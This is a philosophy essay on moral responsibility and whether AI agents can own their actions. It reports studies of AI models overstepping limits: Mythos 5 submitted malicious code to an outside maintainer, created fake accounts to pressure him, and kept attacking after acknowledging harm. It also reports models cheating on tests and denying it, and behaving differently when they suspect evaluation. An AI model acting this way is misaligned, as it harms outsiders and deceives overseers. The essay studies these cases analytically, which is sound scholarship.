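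The process also has to happen before the action. In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of the 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza argue that moral responsibility is historical, meaning that someone is responsible only if the past was a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such properties to being a sunburn, since a burn that looks exactly like a sunburn isn't one unless the sun caused it.

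Drunkenness gives some support to Fischer and Ravizza's view that responsibility depends partly on history. Suppose two people are equally incapable of responding to reasons, one because he chose to drink and the other because someone spiked his orange juice. Only the first is responsible for what he does next. Michael Bratman objects that this shows only that history matters when people can't respond to reasons, and that it might not matter when they can. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the example isn't decisive, but they ask why history should be relevant in one case and not the other.

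The boy takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, and then owns whatever he does from that kind of mechanism, without having to take responsibility again each time he acts. This is realistic, since hardly anyone stops before an action to reflect on whether others could fairly resent it. It also means that Matilda can't disown her evening at the dance by saying she wasn't herself, as she could if people had to own each act separately. She has long accepted that people may resent what she decides to do, and she decided to stay. If a hypnotist had kept her there, she would have acted from a different kind of mechanism, for which she had never taken responsibility.

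How much a person owns depends on how broadly we define each kind of mechanism. If deciding in anger is a different kind of mechanism from deciding calmly, a man who has never accepted responsibility for his temper doesn't own what he does in a rage. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of how to tell mechanisms apart, and they rely on intuition about clear cases. Ishtiyaque Haji, who defends a similar theory, is more specific and holds fixed the desire that led to the action and the person's scheme of values. Carl Ginet would drop mechanisms and ask whether the agent, as she actually was at the time, would have responded to other reasons. Fischer likes the suggestion but suspects that it faces the same problem, because someone must still say which facts about her belong to the agent "as she actually was".

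### Denying that one is a fair target

Mele's most awkward example is a philosopher called Phil, who becomes a hard determinist: he believes that determinism is true and that nobody is morally responsible for anything, although he regards responsibility as a useful myth. He still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly. But he sincerely denies that he is a fair target of resentment or gratitude, so he fails Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition. They accepted that he is therefore not morally responsible.

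This seems far too easy a way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that failing to see oneself as the source of a moral harm is often exactly what makes a person guilty. But ordinary denial of guilt wouldn't free anyone under this theory. A bully who says his victims had it coming still believes that people in general are fair targets for blame, and he will probably resent anyone who bullies him. Phil would have to sincerely reject that belief altogether. McKenna suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could judge this by how people behave rather than by their philosophical opinions. If Phil is indignant when a colleague steals his idea, he may not have given up the belief.

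Even if Phil's denial is sincere, Fischer and Ravizza think that sanctions and incentives would still be appropriate for him, so a court could presumably fine him for theft. And if he had studied hard determinism to stop feeling guilty about his thefts, we might trace responsibility for the later ones back to that decision, as with the man who chose to drink. But neither point makes Phil responsible for his thefts if he is honest, consistent and convinced by the arguments.

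For that version of Phil, Fischer and Ravizza have to explain why a belief about oneself should make any difference. They reply that the reactive attitudes respond to a quality in behaviour they call "self-engagement". An addict who takes a drug because he knows that resistance is futile is passive about what he does, and so is a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and lets the boat drift. They suggest that Phil is passive in a similar way, because he doesn't see what he does as an exercise of freedom. They admit that they hardly know how to argue for this, but point out that Galen Strawson (P. F. Strawson's son) shares the intuition that people are free partly because they see themselves as free.

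The comparison doesn't work well. The addict and the sailor believe that their choices will make no difference, whereas Phil knows that if he helps a student, the student will be better off. Fischer acknowledged this in 2006, noting that the addict and the sailor don't see themselves as the source of what happens, while Phil fails only to see himself as a fair target. He was willing to consider dropping the fair-target belief from the theory. A person would then own her mechanism if she saw, on appropriate evidence, that her choices have effects in the world. By 2010 Fischer said he could, if necessary, drop the subjective element altogether and keep his main claims, including the claim that responsibility is historical.

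Part of the fair-target belief may be worth keeping. A toddler who doesn't understand what his sister's anger is about can't yet take part in holding people responsible. Phil understands such anger completely but thinks it rests on a mistake. If the two differ in responsibility, as they seem to, then responsibility depends on understanding what it would be to deserve resentment, not on accepting that one deserves it.

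Mele also asks about a community of beings who have no emotions but hold beliefs about what they morally ought to do. They would never see themselves as targets of resentment, because none of them feels any. Fischer and Ravizza answer that whether such beings meet the subjective condition for responsibility depends on what moral responsibility is. On what they call the "ledger" view, to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of moral judgments, such as the judgment that one acted wrongly. An emotionless being like Spock of *Star Trek* could see himself as a target of those judgments, and that would be enough to meet the condition. So their theory does not tie ownership to feelings in every version, but it does require agents to see themselves as open to some kind of moral assessment.

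### What counts as appropriate evidence

The evidence requirement excludes beliefs that come from deception, brainwashing or trickery. If a hypnotist made someone believe that others could fairly resent her, her belief would be right, but she would have no evidence for it. Other people can still play a large part in forming a belief that meets the requirement. The boy's father, for example, may turn him round to look at his crying sister, and the boy then believes he has hurt her because he can see that he has. Critics ask whether a clever enough manipulator could meet even this requirement, a problem that also arises for agents whose values someone else has designed.

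Another difficulty is that, although the boy can easily see that he knocked the tower over, it is less clear what evidence he has that his sister's anger is fair. If accepting that it is fair is part of what makes him a responsible agent, he can't first discover that he is responsible and then accept that the anger is fair. He does have other evidence. He knew that she would mind, and he has seen how people treat one another when someone breaks things on purpose. But his father has that evidence too, and if it shows that the anger is fair, it presumably does so whether or not the boy agrees. His acceptance then looks more like a sign that he has become responsible than part of what makes him so. Fischer's proposal to drop the fair-target belief would remove this difficulty along with the problem of Phil.

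### Identifying with one's desires

Frankfurt has a rival account of what makes an action a person's own, which doesn't depend on beliefs about blame. He distinguishes desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. A psychotherapist might want to feel a craving for narcotics, to understand a patient better, without wanting the craving to make her take any. If she did want it to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. In his view, a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. So an addict who hates his craving doesn't take the drug of his own free will, but one who is glad of it does, even though he couldn't resist it if he tried.

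Frankfurt's account works better than Fischer and Ravizza's for Phil, but worse for Matilda. Phil may want to be moved by other people's needs, and if so, he acts of his own free will when he helps a student. If Matilda is happy to be someone who puts dancing before her mother, her staying is her own. But if she stays while wishing that her concern for her mother moved her instead, she fails Frankfurt's test, and he seems to excuse her for being weak-willed. Fischer and Ravizza hold her responsible either way, because her deliberation responds to reasons and she took responsibility for it long ago.

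Gary Watson pointed out that people can also be in conflict about their second-order desires. If a desire becomes mine because I want to be moved by it, something must make that second want mine, and a third-order desire would only raise the question again. Frankfurt first replied that a person identifies with a desire when nothing at the higher level opposes it and she judges that more thought wouldn't change her mind. But an addict who has drearily resigned herself to the drug might meet that description. He then added that identification must be active and wholehearted, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza call self-engagement. Both terms name something that the resigned addict lacks, but neither Frankfurt nor Fischer and Ravizza explain clearly what it is.

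Frankfurt also disagrees with Fischer and Ravizza about whether a person's history matters. If a drug has damaged an addict's judgment, and the damage is what makes her glad of her craving, she still acts of her own free will by his test. Fischer and Ravizza can say that she is now acting from a mechanism for which she never took responsibility. Frankfurt accepts such results, even where someone has deliberately given a person a new character.

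Other philosophers don't require a responsible person to hold any particular view of herself. For Susan Wolf, who invented the dictator's son JoJo, responsibility depends on whether a person can act in accordance with what Wolf calls the True and the Good. Someone who can see the right reasons and act on them is responsible, whatever she thinks about praise and blame. Smith's account of answerability gives a similar result, because others can properly ask a person to justify her judgments whether or not she agrees that they may. Phil is responsible on both accounts. Fischer's theory would come close to theirs with the change he considered in 2006. It would no longer excuse someone who denied that anyone could fairly blame her, as long as she knew that her choices had effects. It would still exclude someone who responded to reasons but had no idea that her choices affected anything.

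## Whether an AI could own its actions

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about human beings, but their tests could apply to other agents. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ that lands on Earth, speaks English and interacts with people, though scientists can't yet tell how it works inside. Philosophers have to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. They can observe its behavior, but they must also ask whether it would matter if its brain were made of gummy worms.

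An AI is easier to test than TJ in one respect, because researchers can restart it from the same point many times with one fact changed. To apply Fischer and Ravizza's tests to Matilda, we have to imagine doing this. But language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and blame themselves, so a model talking like a responsible person is weaker evidence that it owns its actions than the same talk would be from TJ.

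### Noticing what matters

Receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, has to include recognising some moral reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on short stories about moral problems. The models had to pick out what mattered, weigh it, explain why it mattered, reach a judgment and name any further information they would want. Ordinary people answered the same questions, and 590 others compared the answers in pairs. On twelve stories from published collections, no model did significantly worse than the humans on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. The researchers had picked the best human answer to each story, so the human competition was fairly strong. However, the stories may have been in the models' training data, and their writers had already left out most of what didn't matter.

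The researchers then prepared twelve new stories that avoided morally loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered. The estimates imply that a judge would still prefer the weakest model's answer to the human one about 41 times in 100; that model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The debt-collecting agent faced this second kind of problem, because nobody had marked the customers' personal details as a moral issue. But all six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

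Fischer and Ravizza also require the reasons an agent recognises to form an intelligible pattern. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, for something similar. In one of three invented jobs, the model worked in technical support and could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had earlier refused one because of the cost. The researchers raised the price in five steps, up to half the customer's monthly pension, and worded each version five ways.

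The models mostly responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 was an exception, recommending it less often up to the fourth price and then more often at the fifth. The models were far less consistent when the wording changed. With the stakes unchanged, a new wording could change how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job.

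Libert and colleagues suggest that each model may have a settled policy that other influences distort, or may have no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. If it has a settled policy, a model that goes wrong under one wording resembles a person who has misread a letter. If it doesn't, it is hard to say that the model recognised a reason at all. We blame agents for particular acts, so behaving sensibly on average over thousands of runs wouldn't show that the debt-collecting agent recognised the reason to stay out of these customers' accounts.

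### Calling it harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

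Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode to see what the model would do with better information. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 corrections, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They let the model carry on while another program made up the responses, so that the model couldn't reach anyone. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

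With about four corrections, the model more often than not answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 corrections, it carried on in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared an attack. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still carried on in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm a real person. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

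If Mythos 5 is like Matilda, who admits that she should go to her mother but keeps dancing, Fischer and Ravizza would say that it recognised a reason without acting on it. They might add that it was capable of acting on reasons, since an explicit instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. But Matilda makes her admission while she is dancing, whereas the researchers questioned one continuation of the summary and watched the attack in another. Fischer and Ravizza's tests hold fixed the mechanism that produced the act, and answering a question may be a different mechanism from working through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult work.

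It is therefore unclear whether the mechanism behind the attack recognised the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A driver may know that children live on his street and not think of them while he speeds. If a passenger had asked, he would have said that he was putting them at risk, and we blame him for not thinking of it himself. If Mythos 5 resembles him, it was negligent rather than weak-willed. But the driver who speeds is the same person who would have answered the passenger, whereas it is less obvious that two continuations of one summary are the same agent.

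When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common mistake was to treat a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

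Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and people do it too. An embezzler may persuade himself that he is only borrowing the money, but we still blame him, because ignorance is no excuse when it is a person's own fault. It is harder to say that Mythos 5's bias was its own fault, since the researchers suspect that its training favoured whatever reasoning let it finish its tasks.

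The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. These rates don't measure how well the models respond to moral reasons, because the models held back for different reasons. According to their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back mainly because of practical difficulties, such as failing to get an email account. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 more often held back because the attack was harmful or out of scope. So GPT-5.5, which never attacked, may have cared less about the victims than GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which sometimes did. Anthropic's newer models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. A person who behaves well because she thinks someone is watching is responding to a reason, but others can't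 rely on that reason when she is alone. These interpretations assume that a model's written reasoning reflects what moved it, which the researchers could not independently check.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, anticipated this kind of difficulty. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might represent complex moral judgments but questions whether it has enough control to act on them. The replay partly supports this doubt. Facts about the victim didn't stop Mythos 5, but an instruction usually did. This suggests it could act on reasons of some kind, though there was little sign that harm to a stranger was one of them.

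### Knowing which acts are its own

The ownership condition requires an agent to see itself as the source of what it does. AI agents routinely do this in a simple form. For example, if an agent edits a program and then gets an error message, it has to work out whether its own edit caused the error to finish the job.

Mythos 5 occasionally lost track of what it had done itself. In about 2% of answers about the maintainer, it treated a message or code change it had submitted as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 21%, it pointed out that the project suited the exercise's theme, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Fischer and Ravizza's small boy would make the same kind of mistake if he took the blocks he had knocked over as proof that someone else had been in the room.

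A harder test is whether a model can tell its own words from words someone else inserted into its reply. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this method to insert an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also planted a representation of the word in the network's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and could invent a reason for it.

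The result suggests that the model compares what it has said with some trace of its earlier processing, rather than only judging whether the word looks strange. That would be a modest case of seeing oneself as a source on the basis of evidence, as Fischer and Ravizza require. The result also means that someone with access to the network can make a model accept as its own a word it never chose, much as a hypnotist might with a person. The ability was unreliable, and even a model that recognised its own words perfectly might not recognise that it had wronged anyone.

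### Meaning an apology

An agent must also accept that it is a fair target of blame. In its published constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes. A Claude model that says a mistake was its own is doing what Anthropic wanted, and it might say so whether or not it saw itself as a fair target of blame. Denials have the same problem, since a model trained to call itself a mere tool would do so whatever was true of it.

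Lies are no easier to interpret. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A lie can show that someone understands blame very well, even though it looks like the opposite of owning one's actions. People often lie about what they have done because they know that others could fairly blame them. A model could also deny cheating because it had lost track of what it did, or because denials are common in the text it learned from.

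Unprompted conduct would be better evidence. For example, the debt-collecting agent might stop halfway through, tell the clerk what it had done, return the money and refuse a similar request the following week. It might also decline the blame for a transfer that the clerk had made herself, since an agent that apologises for everything has probably learned only that people like apologies. Objecting when another program misused the firm's own passwords would also be evidence, since McKenna suggested judging Phil by whether he resents people who wrong him. And the agent's view of itself would have to influence it during the work, which is when Mythos 5's actions didn't match its answers.

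A company could train a model to do all these things too. The training alone wouldn't make them a performance, since parents also tell a child to say sorry to his sister long before he means it. At some point his apology becomes sincere, partly because he now cares about her and acts accordingly when his parents are out. Nobody has a comparable way to tell when this has happened in a language model, though tests that compare a model's statements with its behavior across many situations would catch at least the most obvious cases of insincerity.

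The evidence requirement raises a further problem. A language model has read far more about blame than any child has experienced, but nearly all of it concerns human beings. To conclude that people could fairly blame it, the model would need evidence that it resembles human beings in the relevant ways, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. A careful AI might reasonably remain undecided, and on the original version of Fischer and Ravizza's theory it would then escape responsibility, as Phil does, just by following the evidence. Fischer later considered dropping the requirement that agents believe they are fair targets of blame. That change would avoid this result, and many AI agents arguably already know that their choices have effects.

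### Whether it has to feel anything

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that an algorithm that feels nothing can't be a moral agent. The title refers to philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Véliz thinks that one must know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it. In her view, a being without feelings could only hold values as items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance. It might avoid hurting people, but not because it understood what was bad about hurting them.

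Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, but that existing AI systems still aren't moral agents. In Semler's view, they lack mental states, whether these are attributed by interpreting behaviour or require the right kind of inner representations, and so they can't act intentionally. They also fall far short in moral understanding and in responding to moral reasons. An AI could in principle become a moral agent by gaining these capacities.

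Semler separates two types of moral agency. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, and a responsible moral agent can also properly be held responsible for its actions. The wind can destroy a house without being either. If an AI were only the first type, it could wrong the customers by entering their accounts without being responsible for it. Such an AI would be close to the middle region where Sparrow puts child soldiers. Semler thinks the distinction helps identify genuine responsibility gaps. It also means that showing an AI had done wrong wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

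The claim that AI systems lack intentions has become harder to defend since Semler finished the dissertation in January 2025, at least for anyone who judges by behaviour. Mythos 5 chose a target, disguised malicious code and invented people to vouch for it, and these actions are difficult to describe without mentioning what it was trying to do. The claim about moral reasons has held up better, given how little the truth about the maintainer affected the attacks.

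The attacks don't settle Véliz's question. Mythos 5 could say that a real person would be harmed and carry on regardless, as one might expect of a system that can list harm as a consideration without knowing what it feels like. But people who know what pain is like often hurt others, and Opus 5 usually held back although nobody has shown that it feels more than Mythos 5 does. A person born unable to feel physical pain can also know that it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz could correctly answer that such a person still knows fear, grief and other kinds of suffering, and it is hard to find a human who has never suffered at all.

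### Whether an optimiser can treat anything as forbidden

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets consciousness aside and argues that today's language models can't respond to norms because of how developers build them. To respond to norms, an agent must treat some acts as forbidden rather than weigh them against their benefits, and must stop when it is about to commit one. Sarma compares a pilot with an autopilot whose instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot keeps looking for the best course, while the pilot stops following the instruments because continuing would be impermissible however well it scored.

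According to Sarma, a common training method prevents language models from owning their actions. People rank a model's outputs, a second network learns from those rankings to give each output a single score, and further training pushes the model towards higher scores. That score combines accuracy, politeness and safety on one scale, so a large enough reward could always outweigh a prohibition. Making the penalty enormous wouldn't help, because the system would still be weighing it against the reward.

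This argument moves too quickly from how developers train a model to what the trained model does. The score shapes the network during training, but the trained model doesn't normally calculate that score in use. Natural selection also works with something like a single measure, reproductive success, and it produced people who wouldn't sell their children at any price. Sarma holds that people use optimisation without consisting of it, whereas maximising an objective determines everything a language model does. But the argument still has to show that this is true of a trained model.

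Some behaviour also counts against Sarma's conclusion. In one simulated run, Opus 5 reasoned that a similar attack was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Sarma would presumably call this mimicry, like other outputs that resemble commitment. But if every refusal is mimicry, no behaviour could count against the thesis, and Mythos 5's attacks can't count for it either. Mythos 5 does seem to have put a goal ahead of a prohibition in the three runs where it carried on despite an instruction not to attack. Those runs show that training can produce such a model, but they don't show that it can't produce any other kind.

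### Asking for less

Perhaps these requirements are higher than the ones people apply to each other. Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that we praise and blame people for their conduct, because nobody can observe another person's reasons directly. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house to watch the end of a match, his friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant experience to avoid next time, but it doesn't directly make him better at seeing why promises matter. In Gogoshin's view, someone who can reliably meet society's moral expectations is responsible enough, and so is a robot that can do the same, although it wouldn't feel the pain of disapproval that keeps people behaving well.

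One advantage of Gogoshin's standard is that people could test whether an AI meets it. It would probably exclude Mythos 5, which behaved badly in most of the simulated scenarios. But the AIs that most clearly met the standard would be the least likely to break into anyone's bank account, so it offers little help with the harms that are supposed to produce a responsibility gap. A reliable robot might still do something terrible once. The victims would learn from its good record only that this was unusual, and they would want to know whether it understood what it was doing to them.

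Gogoshin describes two other defences of the idea that machines can be responsible. List requires more than good conduct, and his conditions are much like those he proposed with Pettit. He thinks researchers have to investigate whether any machine meets them, and sees no reason to rule it out beforehand. Tigard suggests that a machine might be responsible in one sense and not in others. That seems the most natural description of Mythos 5. The attack is attributable to it if an AI can have aims at all, and one can sensibly ask it to justify what it did, even if its justification is poor. The evidence gives much less reason to think that it is a proper target of blame.

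### Which self would do the owning

Suppose the clerk asks the debt-collecting agent the next morning why it took a customer's rent money. The run that made the transfer has ended, so a new run reads the log and replies that it did this and should not have. The new run may be admitting to its own action, like a woman reading her old diary, or it may be apologising for another's, like a new employee who reads his predecessor's file and apologises on behalf of the department.

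Both runs use the same weights, the stored numbers that training produces, but the weights seem more like a temperament than like someone who could own an action. One set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once, and the runs can behave very differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only a minority of AISI's original runs. Libert and colleagues report that sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, could change a model's rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. They conclude that the same weights can produce agents of differing moral competence.

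Another candidate is the character the model presents, such as Claude. A character can persist from one run to the next and even from one model to its successor, and it is the character that says "I". But it may not be very stable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a settled one of its own. And if Claude is the agent, it attacked the maintainer in every replay that used Mythos 5 and all 16 corrections, but in none that used Opus 5.5. People change too, but usually not this much within a few hours.

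The individual run, with its instructions, tools and memory, fits Fischer and Ravizza's account of action best, because it contains the deliberation that led to the break-in. It fits their account of history less well, because the boy has years to take responsibility for his deliberation, whereas a run may last an hour and begins with whatever view of itself its training and instructions have given it. Little of that history need be the run's own. In AISI's replay, the researchers rewrote the summary that served as the model's memory, and the model carried on from there.

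These candidates could be combined on the model of a company. Employees come and go, but List argues that a company can make moral judgments through lasting arrangements such as an ethics committee or a compliance department. A firm could similarly give its AI agent a permanent record of what earlier runs had done and commitments that later runs had to keep. The whole arrangement, including the weights, the instructions and the record, would then own the break-in. The developer would have supplied the weights, while the firm would have written most of the instructions and decided what the agent remembered. The firm would therefore have helped make the agent it wanted its customers to blame.

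## Whether being designed by others defeats ownership

Most arguments against robot responsibility are that robots lack some capacity, and engineers can reply that they will build it into the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) suppose that robots have consciousness, emotions, desires about their own desires and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They still doubt that such robots would be responsible, because engineers gave them these capacities, and responsibility depends partly on how an agent acquired its capacities.

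### Values that someone else put there

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the work of Alfred Mele, who describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth becomes Ann's "psychological twin". She loves her long days in the office and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

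Beth would pass Frankfurt's test, since she wants to be moved by the desires that move her. But Mele thinks Ann is autonomous, meaning she governs herself, and Beth is not. If he is right, the difference must lie in their histories, because their present psychology is the same in every relevant way.

The dean destroyed values that Beth had worked out for herself, whereas a new AI model may have no earlier values to destroy. Mele addresses this by imagining a devil who creates an agent with its values, and its reasons for identifying with them, already in place. The devil overrides nothing, but Mele still counts the values as compelled if the agent's own psychology prevents it from doing anything that would enable it to get rid of them. On his view, a compelled value isn't authentically the agent's if the agent didn't arrange the compulsion itself.

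Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the position of the devil's creature. A robot that learns needs some objective to start with, such as a formula that scores its performance, or it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Engineers choose this objective, the robot can't discard it, and it guides everything the robot learns afterwards. So a robot's learning doesn't free it from its makers, even when the robot surprises them.

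A language model doesn't normally use its training score after training, so the compelled value would have to be something training left behind. One candidate is a tendency to favour whatever reasoning lets the model finish its task, which researchers suspected in Mythos 5. A model can't retrain itself halfway through a job to remove a tendency like that.

A more serious difficulty is that people have compelled values too. Most parents couldn't stop caring about their children if they tried, and they never arranged to be that way. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that nobody engineered the parents, because they accept that compulsion need not come from an agent. Instead, they appeal to the kind of process that determined someone's values. Gudmunsen objects in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) that this defends only the general idea that people can be responsible in a deterministic world. Hakli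 and Mäkelä still have to explain why engineering is the wrong kind of process when genes and upbringing are not.

### Making someone who will do a particular thing

Derk Pereboom's sequence of cases, which Mickelson (2017) discusses in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, shows how hard it is to draw that line. In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White. In the first, neuroscientists use something like radio to produce each of his mental states from moment to moment. In the second, they can't control him directly, but they created him and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, which in his circumstances leads him to kill her. In the third, overbearing parents trained him rigorously when he was young. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix everything he does.

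The first Plum has no irresistible desires, and his deliberation responds to reasons, including moral ones. Pereboom still expects readers to agree that this Plum isn't responsible. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next affects responsibility, so the ordinary man in the last case isn't responsible either.

Writing out every step of an AI agent's reasoning would be like what the neuroscientists do in the first case. Training is closer to the programming and the strict upbringing, since a developer shapes how a model weighs reasons and then leaves it to decide. But the full argument applies to humans as much as to AI. If it is right, a human burglar in a deterministic world would be no more responsible than the debt-collecting agent, and responsibility gaps would be everywhere. Mickelson thinks such arguments may support an even broader conclusion, that nobody can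 act freely in any world, because what people are like to begin with is a matter of luck.

In Mele's zygote case, a goddess named Diana knows the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe, and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote that she has worked out will grow into Ernie, a healthy and self-controlled man who will deliberate well and decide to bring the event about. Thirty years later, he does. If the way Diana made Ernie means he isn't responsible, and his zygote is no different in any relevant way from other zygotes in such a universe, then nobody there is responsible for anything. Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible.

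Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), starts with an ordinary conception instead of one designed by Diana. John and Mary's contraception fails, and they have a son, Ernie, who thirty years later does the same thing as the Ernie whom Diana designed. It would be absurd to say that his responsibility depends on whether his parents wanted a baby. Fischer thinks it wouldn't depend on their plans for him either, even if they had conceived him at that exact moment so that he would one day do this very thing. Replacing the parents with Diana should then change nothing. Fischer admits that people who start with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion, and calls the result a stalemate. Surveying philosophers' intuitions may not resolve it, and Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, reports that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases don't support the zygote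 argument.

AI developers are not much like Diana. A developer wants a model that finishes tasks, follows instructions and avoids harm, but the developer can't calculate what the model will do for a clerk with a list of unpaid invoices. Nobody at the developer wanted the agent to enter anyone's bank account. The developer is more like the neuroscientists who made Plum selfish, at least in the version Mickelson quotes, where the killing merely results from how they programmed him. In the version Gudmunsen quotes, the neuroscientists intend the killing.

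Robyn Repko Waller argues that a designer's intention does matter. On Waller's view, a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about. This would not excuse the debt-collecting agent. It would help an agent whose developer had secretly trained it to rob people, but then someone at the developer would be to blame for the robberies, and there would be no gap for the agent to fill. So if the designer's intention is what makes design an excuse, an agent will have that excuse mainly when a human is to blame.

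Gudmunsen agrees with Fischer that a designer's intentions are irrelevant, but draws a different conclusion. Suppose Diana foresees that implanting the zygote will also make Mary value something new and act on it twenty years later. Diana doesn't care about this effect, but Gudmunsen thinks she has still manipulated Mary. If so, a developer could undermine a model's autonomy through side effects of training that the developer never wanted.

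### Parents, evolution and developers

Frankfurt, who thinks a person's history doesn't matter, accepts that a manipulator could create a morally free agent, and Gary Watson agrees. On this view, an AI with the right present structure would own its actions, whoever built it. The view also implies that Beth is as responsible as Ann from the moment the brainwashers finish, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

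Fischer avoids that problem by treating Beth and Ernie differently. The dean's brainwashers replaced a way of deciding that was already Beth's own, but a person can own a way of deciding that someone gave him at the start. By this standard, training a model before its release looks more like making Ernie than like brainwashing Beth. But if the debt-collecting agent had built up a record of settled commitments over a year of work, and the firm rewrote that record overnight to make the agent more aggressive, the firm would be doing roughly what the dean did to Beth.

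Gudmunsen wants to excuse Ernie without excusing everybody, and borrows Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of an action's "causal source", which is whatever is most strongly and reliably connected to the action across different circumstances. A woman's decision to go home is normally the causal source of her going, because she would have stayed out if she had decided to. It isn't the source if a kidnapper would have taken her home whatever she decided. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent isn't responsible for an action whose causal source is something another agent did.

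Ordinary people mostly pass this test. Parents don't choose their child's genes, and their later influence is rarely the source of most of what he does, although a childhood in a cult might be. Evolution and chance aren't agents, so their influence doesn't count against his owning his actions. Developers are agents, and Gudmunsen holds that they are the source of most of what today's AI systems do. Designers who want a certain result will adjust the design to get it, as someone designing a golf ball for use on the Moon would make it heavier.

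That reasoning works for results that designers want, but the developer would have tried to prevent the break-in if it had foreseen it. It would not have adjusted the training to make sure that the agent still broke into the accounts under different circumstances. The break-in may well have been more strongly connected to what the agent found in the firm's files, and how the agent interpreted it, than to anything the developer did.

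In replays of Mythos 5's attack, switching to Opus 5.5 made more difference than correcting Mythos 5's beliefs about its victim. This evidence is less favourable to the AI, because it suggests training mattered more than what the model learned during the run. However, a cruel man's behaviour may also depend more on his character than on what he knows about his victims, and people don't usually excuse him for that.

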